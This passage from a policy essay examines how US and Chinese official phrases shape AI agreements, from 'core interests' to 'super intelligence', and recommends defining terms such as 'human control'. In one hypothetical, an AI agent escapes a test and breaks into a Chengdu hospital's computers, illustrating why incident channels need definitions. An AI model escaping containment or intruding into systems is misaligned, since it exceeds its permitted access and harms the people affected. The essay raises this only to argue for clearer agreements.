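The agreements that followed do not match the list well. The Lima statement concerned nuclear decisions, a topic outside the study's categories. The channel for AI incidents that the governments announced in September 2026 is closest to the disclosure category, where the study found weak overlap. Two agreements are too few to prove a pattern. Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that common ground does not necessarily show where dialogue would be most valuable.

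Their more useful suggestion is to choose the forum by subject, leaving the national security risks of AI to government talks and discussing reliability in technical standards bodies, where engineers can treat it as a matter of product safety.

### The declaration that both governments declined

The main counterexample is the declaration from the military AI summit in Spain in February 2026. Of the 85 countries that took part, 35 signed it, while China and the United States both declined.

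In the Foreign Ministry's account, which Geopolitechs translates, Li Chijiang of China's delegation called for "a bottom line of prudence and responsibility", a "people-centered" approach, weapon systems that "always remain under human control", and "AI for good". These are the four phrases that drafters most often consider borrowing, yet his government did not sign. An approved phrase makes it easier to refuse as well as to agree, because a delegation can use it to sound constructive either way.

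"Responsible" was already a central word in both the declaration on the use of military AI and the ministry's statement, and China has used the phrase "prudent and responsible" since 2021. The statement is more distinctive on power. In it, the ministry asks countries to give up "the obsession with absolute military advantage", protect the strategic balance and let the UN play its part in making rules by broad consensus. Replacing "responsible" with another phrase would not meet these demands about who holds the advantage and who writes the rules.

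The ministry's account gives no reason for the refusal. Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Party committee's newspaper, Beijing Daily, offers several. The table lists them, with an assessment of whether official Chinese wording could have dealt with each one.

| Jin's reason | Could Chinese phrases have removed it? |
|---|---|
| "Responsible use" is too vague | No. "AI for good" is at least as vague. |
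| Nothing offsets the lead of countries that started early | No. The text would need a new provision. |
| Some provisions may contain ideological bias | Perhaps, if the bias was in the wording. |
| China needs room to develop its own military AI | No. |
| Countries cannot verify compliance without exposing military secrets | No. |

Jin is a journalist, so his list of objections may not be the ministry's. But it fits the official statement, and only his complaint about bias could stem mainly from foreign-sounding language. His objection to vagueness is a reason not to use the official phrases, since adding them would have made the text vaguer.

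The American refusal is even harder to blame on unfamiliar terms, because the text's central term, "responsible", was already in the title of Washington's own 2023 declaration on military AI. Jin attributes the refusal mainly to a wish to keep America's technological lead and its freedom to deploy weapons. His account of American motives is hostile and should be read with caution, but whatever the motives were, familiar wording did not secure agreement.

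This case shows that a declaration can include official Chinese phrases, sincerely meant, and still face an obstacle unrelated to its wording. China's refusal in Seoul in 2024 to accept a text that said "human control" suggests the same. Familiar wording may still have helped, because a worse-worded declaration might have attracted fewer than 35 signatures, but no one can rerun the summit with different language to find out.

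### Other reasons for refusal

American export controls on advanced chips are the rival explanation with the most evidence. Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three survey experiments in China between 2019 and 2021. Randomly chosen respondents who were reminded of American trade barriers supported free trade less than the others did. Two further experiments produced the same result for cooperation on technology.

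Events outside the survey suggested the same thing. The first survey was in April 2019, during a truce in the trade war. In May, Trump raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese exports from 10% to 25%, and his administration effectively barred American companies from supplying Huawei. Average support for free trade was far lower in the next survey.

A wish to punish the United States explained only a small part of the effect. Respondents also became less willing to trade with the world in general. If Chinese opinion on AI works similarly, a new chip restriction could reduce support for a UN agreement as well as for a deal with Washington. Removing American terms, or even American authors, from a proposal would not prevent that.

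These were ordinary citizens, though Steinberg and Tan cite research showing that the Chinese government is attentive to public opinion on such matters. Export controls also cannot explain every refusal. The Biden administration expanded them four times, yet China attended the talks in Geneva and agreed to the Lima statement. Controls probably matter most when a proposal would limit China's most advanced models.

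A proposal can also stall because the delegations are badly matched, as they were in Geneva, where American technical experts met Chinese diplomats. Adding someone who tests AI models to the Chinese delegation would have helped more than changing the wording. Plainer wording might have helped a little, since a diplomat without technical training could follow "the model deceives its testers" more easily than "deceptive alignment". But the official phrase "safe, reliable, controllable" would not have told the diplomats any more about what the Americans wanted.

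Exclusion is a separate grievance. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both countries want labels that show where AI-generated content comes from. Leading American companies work on this through the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, and the researchers suggest that it include Chinese companies or set up a separate dialogue with them. The two sides already share enough vocabulary for that discussion, but Chinese companies need to be included, or at least have a way to comment before the standard is final. Jin makes a similar complaint about governments when he accuses Washington of preferring "small-circle" rules that it writes with its allies.

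The evidence suggests that wording has a small effect, probably largest late in a negotiation, when both governments already want an agreement and their officials need a sentence that each can publish. Earlier, chip controls, delegations and membership are likely to matter more. Drafters usually have no power over these, so it is still reasonable for them to work on the wording.

The drafter can also use wording to find the real objection. A Track II participant could show Chinese colleagues two versions of the same clause, one translated literally from technical English and one written in plain Chinese with a few official phrases, and ask which a ministry could accept. If they prefer the second, the wording was part of the problem. If they reject both, the participant should ask next about who would carry out the tests, who would see the results and what China would get in return.

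## What a drafter concedes by using Chinese official phrases

Official Chinese wording seems to help a proposal a little, so borrowing it makes sense if it has no drawbacks. Critics think it has some, and their argument starts from discourse power (话语权), the ability to set the terms in which others discuss an issue. The character 权 can mean either "power" or "right", so the term covers both a country's right to speak and its ability to make others adopt its terms. Bandurski and colleagues describe China pursuing discourse power both in negotiations over single words in treaties and resolutions and in a wider contest over the purpose of the international order.

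The Party has also borrowed many terms itself. Its leaders partly blamed the student protests of 1989 on liberal ideas such as democracy and human rights. According to Bandurski and colleagues, they took these terms into official doctrine rather than simply banning them, and gave them new meanings that did not threaten the Party's hold on power. From the early 1990s, new institutes developed Chinese versions of these ideas. "Human rights" entered the constitution in 2004, and officials now routinely defend the crackdowns in Xinjiang and Hong Kong in the name of human rights.

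Borrowing a rival's words is not always a concession. But the Party had institutes, newspapers and schools to establish new meanings for the words it borrowed, and a Western drafter who borrows "people-centered" has nothing comparable.

The critics make two predictions. First, when a government accepts a Chinese phrase, Beijing will act as if that government had also accepted the wider claims China attaches to it. Second, two governments will sign the same words, mean different things by them, and discover the difference only when they need the agreement to work. Three older phrases are the best test of the first prediction because enough time has passed to see how Beijing has used them.

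### "Core interests", 2009

In November 2009, Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao issued a joint statement in Beijing that called respect for each other's "core interests" (核心利益) extremely important. The statement did not define the term, but China's senior foreign policy official, Dai Bingguo, had done so in Washington that July. He listed China's political system and state security, its sovereignty and territorial integrity, and its steady economic and social development. The Americans already had Beijing's definition when they accepted the phrase.

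Beijing soon used the joint statement against them. In early 2010 Obama approved about $6.4 billion in arms sales to Taiwan and met the Dalai Lama. China suspended military exchanges over the arms sales, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman complained that the meeting went against the statement's principles. It also remained unclear what counted as a "core interest". In April 2013 another spokesperson told reporters that the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, were one, but the ministry's published transcript was vaguer.

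Washington only partly dropped the phrase "core interests". The joint statement from Hu's visit in January 2011 left it out, but the two presidents also reaffirmed the 2009 statement, which contained it.

China had objected to arms sales and to meetings with the Dalai Lama for decades, and it would have objected to Obama's even without the phrase. Obama went ahead with both. The phrase did not change American policy, but it let Beijing also accuse Washington of breaking a promise.

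### "New type of major-country relations", 2013

Xi proposed a "new type of major-country relations" (新型大国关系) before he became China's leader and explained it to Obama at Sunnylands, California, in June 2013. Its three parts were no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect, and win-win cooperation. In Chinese usage, mutual respect included respect for "core interests", a phrase Washington had dropped in 2011, so the new wording implicitly brought it back.

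American officials usually said "new model" and defined it in their own way, as practical cooperation and careful handling of differences. On 20 November 2013 Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, said that the United States wanted to "operationalize" it. Three days later, China declared an air defense zone over much of the East China Sea, including the islands disputed with Japan. China had surely planned the zone before Rice spoke, but the timing helped critics who thought the phrase made Washington look ready to accept a Chinese sphere of influence. By the time Obama visited Beijing in November 2014, his administration had largely dropped the phrase, though Xi was still using it.

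The phrase returned in March 2017, when Rex Tillerson, President Trump's first secretary of state, repeated its three parts almost word for word in Beijing. Chinese newspapers welcomed this as an American endorsement. That December, the administration described China as a revisionist power in its National Security Strategy. Tillerson may not have known the phrase's history, which is a risk whenever one administration quietly drops a phrase without explaining it to the next.

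### "Community with a shared future" at the UN

"A community with a shared future for mankind" (人类命运共同体) is Xi's phrase for the world order China wants. Bandurski and colleagues describe it as a global community where countries follow their own paths, cooperate where they wish and refrain from criticizing each other. In March 2017 the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously for Resolution 2344 on Afghanistan, which contained the phrase. Chinese officials and state media cited this as evidence that the world had accepted the idea.

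A year later, China used the phrase in its own resolution at the UN Human Rights Council. The resolution passed by 28 votes to 1, with 17 abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against, and its delegate accused China of trying to weaken the UN's human rights system. In June 2020 a follow-up resolution passed by only 23 votes to 16, with 8 abstentions. The council's membership had changed, so the two votes are not strictly comparable, but opposition had grown.

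That same month, Britain, the United States, India and several other countries objected to the words "shared vision for a common future" in a draft declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary. Negotiators replaced them with wording about the common good. The UN had used "common future" for decades, including in the title of *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report that made the term "sustainable development" famous. But by 2020 enough governments associated the words with Beijing to get them removed.

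Governments can vote against a phrase in later resolutions, but they cannot easily remove it from one they have already adopted. Resolution 2344 also mentioned the Belt and Road Initiative, China's infrastructure program. When the mandate of the UN mission in Afghanistan was due for renewal in March 2019, the United States and China argued over whether to keep that reference, and the Council could agree only on a six-month extension. In September it renewed the mandate without mentioning the Belt and Road.

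This last dispute is the most useful warning for a drafter of AI proposals. In all three cases Beijing claimed more than the adopters had intended, as the critics predict, but the United States later withdrew and did not have to change any policy because of a phrase. In the Afghan mission, however, a dispute over a Chinese slogan delayed practical work that had nothing to do with the slogan. An agreement on testing AI models could be delayed in the same way if its renewal depended on keeping the phrase "a shared future".

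In these cases, governments adopted the phrases. A think tank that writes "people-centered" in a report binds nobody. At worst, state media can quote the report as foreign support, so the concession is much smaller until a government copies the words into its own text.

### "Constructive strategic stability", 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days after Foreign Minister Wang Yi's briefing on the visit, the White House published its own account, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). There it described the relationship as resting on "fairness and reciprocity", words the administration often uses about trade.

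In arms control, "strategic stability" has an older and narrower meaning, roughly that neither side would gain by striking first with nuclear weapons. In Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, a comparison of the two governments' accounts for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the Washington meaning is reducing risk between rivals. Wang's meaning was much wider. In the transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he introduces his explanation with the words "This is how China understands it" and describes four kinds of stability:

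- positive, with cooperation as the mainstay;
- healthy, with competition kept within proper limits;
- constant, with manageable differences;
- lasting, with peace, and with respect for each side's core interests.

Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Trump could present trade deals, and Xi could present a new framework for the relationship. The White House did not mention Taiwan, which Beijing treated as central. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* suggests that Xi wanted to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. An analysis in the Greek newspaper To Vima argued that Xi wanted to make Trump's behavior easier to predict, with effects that would outlast Trump's presidency.

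By September the American wording had moved towards China's. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed at the White House on 25 September to base the relationship on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the same three words from the White House fact sheet. "Respect" was new and may have been a courtesy to a guest. The Americans left it out of the fact sheet's title, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

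Wang defined all three words the next day, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The table's last column is an inference about how Beijing could apply each definition to AI.

| Word | Part of Wang's definition | A possible complaint about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | Respecting the other side's core interests and major concerns | American AI companies help to arm Taiwan |
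| Fairness | Not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage" | Chip controls exist to preserve an American lead |
| Reciprocity | Neither side stands above the other | American experts want to test Chinese models but will not let China test theirs |

Seventeen years after the Obama statement, Beijing's account of what an American president agreed to again includes "core interests", although this time the words do not appear in the American text. Wang also gave Chinese meanings to "fairness" and "reciprocity", which were Washington's own words in May, so writing in one's own vocabulary does not prevent Beijing from describing an agreement in its own terms.

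A government can still protect wording it cares about. In September Xi asked the United States to "adhere to" its position of opposing Taiwan independence, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Washington's traditional wording is the weaker "does not support", which Trump used in Shenzhen in November, according to Xinhua's English report. American diplomats have defended that wording for decades. They have no comparable tradition for AI, so they are more likely to accept a new phrase without noticing what it implies.

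The difference in meaning may soon matter in practice. Wang said in May that the phrase was "not a slogan" and should lead to policies and measures. In Shenzhen the two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for it. An AI clause proposed for that plan should not depend on what "strategic stability" means.

### "Super intelligence", an American phrase offered to China

In September 2026 Washington tried to get Beijing to adopt an American term. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Yonhap reports that Trump wanted the change because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", and that he promised all US documents would use the new term. In the American fact sheet, the talks Beijing had announced in May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026) became the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence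 (SI) Dialogue".

The Chinese readout of the White House talks uses "AI" throughout. Two days after the talks, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about the American term. According to Xinhua's English-language report, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), the spokesperson said China attached importance to the US position and respected its choice. The spokesperson added that the parties could discuss the matter further and "seek consensus", which implies they had not yet reached one. This contradicts the White House's account, and Chinese practice since then supports the spokesperson.

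In state television's Chinese text of the reply, the ministry used the phrase 尊重美方的提法, literally "respect the American side's *tifa*", applying the Chinese word for a set phrase to Trump's term. In Wang's Chinese-language briefing the same day, the talks were still called the "China–US artificial intelligence dialogue mechanism" (中美人工智能对话机制).

In November, Xinhua's Chinese readout from Shenzhen used "super intelligence" (超级智能) once, in its summary of Trump's remarks, which lists it alongside farm products and energy as an area for cooperation. Xi's remarks use the ordinary term, 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). The English report omits Trump's sentence.

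Beijing was polite about the foreign phrase, attributed it to the Americans and kept its own. The dialogue and the incident channel went ahead under two names. An American drafter can likewise show respect for "people-centered" without adopting it, by writing that the United States notes China's people-centered approach.

Beijing also had a practical reason for caution, whether or not it influenced the decision. AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans at almost everything. If both governments had adopted the term without a definition, a lawyer could have argued that a channel for "SI incidents" did not cover an ordinary AI agent that had broken into a bank.

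### When loose wording helps and when it harms

"Constructive ambiguity" is diplomats' term for deliberately loose wording that lets both sides sign, and they often associate it with Henry Kissinger. It helped the United States and China in April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans on board. China demanded an apology, which the United States refused to give. The American ambassador then signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance. Chinese media translated this as 深表歉意, which is close to "deeply apologize". Each government described the letter to its public in the terms it needed, and China released the crew.

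The ambiguity did little harm because nobody had to obey the letter. The ambiguity over Taiwan has lasted longer. In the English text of the 1979 communiqué, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses 承认, which usually means "recognize", while the 1972 communiqué had used the weaker 认识到. The two governments have disagreed about the meaning ever since, but the wording let them open embassies. The ambiguity has lasted because they could keep arguing about it without having to settle it on a particular day.

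Safety commitments often lack that time. The clearest current example is the channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but that is only one possible definition.

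Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and gets into a Chengdu hospital's computers. The company tells Washington, where officials see a problem with the hospital's billing records rather than a threat to national security, so they do not use the channel. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to the United States and cannot tell whether it was an accident or an attack. They expect a call only because the channel exists, and the lack of one looks like concealment. The undefined word has therefore made the crisis worse.

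The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. An officer on night duty could apply most of that description. An AI agreement could likewise specify the event to be reported, such as an AI system running on the other country's computers without permission.

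Loose wording may still have been necessary to open the channel at all. Accepting it is reasonable if experts add a definition before the first serious accident.

Ambiguity about military AI has a different danger, which is greatest when one side relies on a vague promise. The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding on keeping humans involved comes from Bessent's two accounts, and Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. If American planners believe that China has accepted a limit that Chinese officers have never heard of, they may wrongly plan for a war in which China observes it.

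### Rules for choosing phrases

People who favor borrowing can answer the critics with four rules. Each reduces the cost of a phrase, though none removes it.

The drafter should prefer phrases with a separate history in American or UN texts. An American official can then defend the words without citing China, and Beijing has a weaker claim to own them. This protection can fade, as it did for "common future", so the drafter should also check how governments have recently voted on a phrase.

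The text should define, in both languages, any phrase that somebody has to act on. Definitions are the best protection against the two sides reading a phrase differently, but they make the negotiation harder because they expose disagreements that the undefined phrase would have hidden.

If the two governments cannot agree on a definition, each should publish its own at the same time. The Track II glossaries did this unofficially, and governments at the UN often explain their votes for similar reasons. In May 2026 only China explained what strategic stability meant. Washington could have published a paragraph saying it understood the phrase to mean a lower risk of war and no change in its policy on Taiwan or technology. It did not, so later readers will find Wang's detailed definition and no American one.

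Finally, slogans should stay in the preamble. That makes renewal easier, because the parties can drop a slogan without reopening the obligations.

The table applies these rules to the main terms.

| Term | Separate US or UN history | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Yes, in the American, British and French nuclear pledge of 2022 | In a clause, with a definition |
| Loss of control | Partly; the Bletchley Declaration refers to problems of control | In a clause that lists the events covered |
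| Safe, reliable, controllable | Partly; "safe" and "reliable" are in the American UN resolution of 2024 | In the preamble |
| Bottom-line thinking | No | Write "plan for the worst case" |
| Red line | Yes, but usually as a warning | Name the forbidden act |
| People-centered | Yes, at the UN since 2003 | In the preamble, as 以人为本 |
| AI for good | Yes, in the name of a UN agency's summit since 2017 | In the preamble |
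| Constructive strategic stability | Only "strategic stability", in arms control | Leave out of AI texts |
| Super intelligence | American, but new as an official term | Let each side use its own word, and list the systems covered |
| Community with a shared future | No; China brought it to the UN | Leave out |

"Human control" is the best of these phrases, but it is still political. In Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), Jiang Bin, a Chinese defense spokesperson, calls for human control of all relevant weapon systems. He was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Beijing can therefore use the phrase to criticize Washington. An American can reply that Washington pledged human control of nuclear weapons first, but has no such reply to "human primacy", the newer phrase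 Jiang used beside it, so a drafter has little reason to borrow that one.

The worst phrases to borrow are those that describe the whole relationship with China or the whole world, such as "strategic stability" and "shared future". They add nothing to a rule about testing models, and Beijing uses them to make its broadest claims.

Chinese official phrases can also lose a proposal support in Washington. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. "Global AI governance" is in the title of China's 2023 initiative and appears throughout its diplomacy. A drafter who uses the phrase to please Beijing could lose the support of Kratsios, whose office would have to work on the proposal. "Human control" is less risky because the Trump administration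 has itself committed to keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

For a phrase that does go into a clause, two sentences can deal with both of the critics' predictions:

> In this text, "human control" means that a named person can stop the system at any time and has the time and information needed to decide whether to. The phrase does not express a position on any other matter between the two governments.

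The first sentence gives both sides the same meaning, and the second makes it harder for Beijing to attach other claims later. If Chinese negotiators accept the first but resist the second, the drafter should ask which other matter they have in mind.
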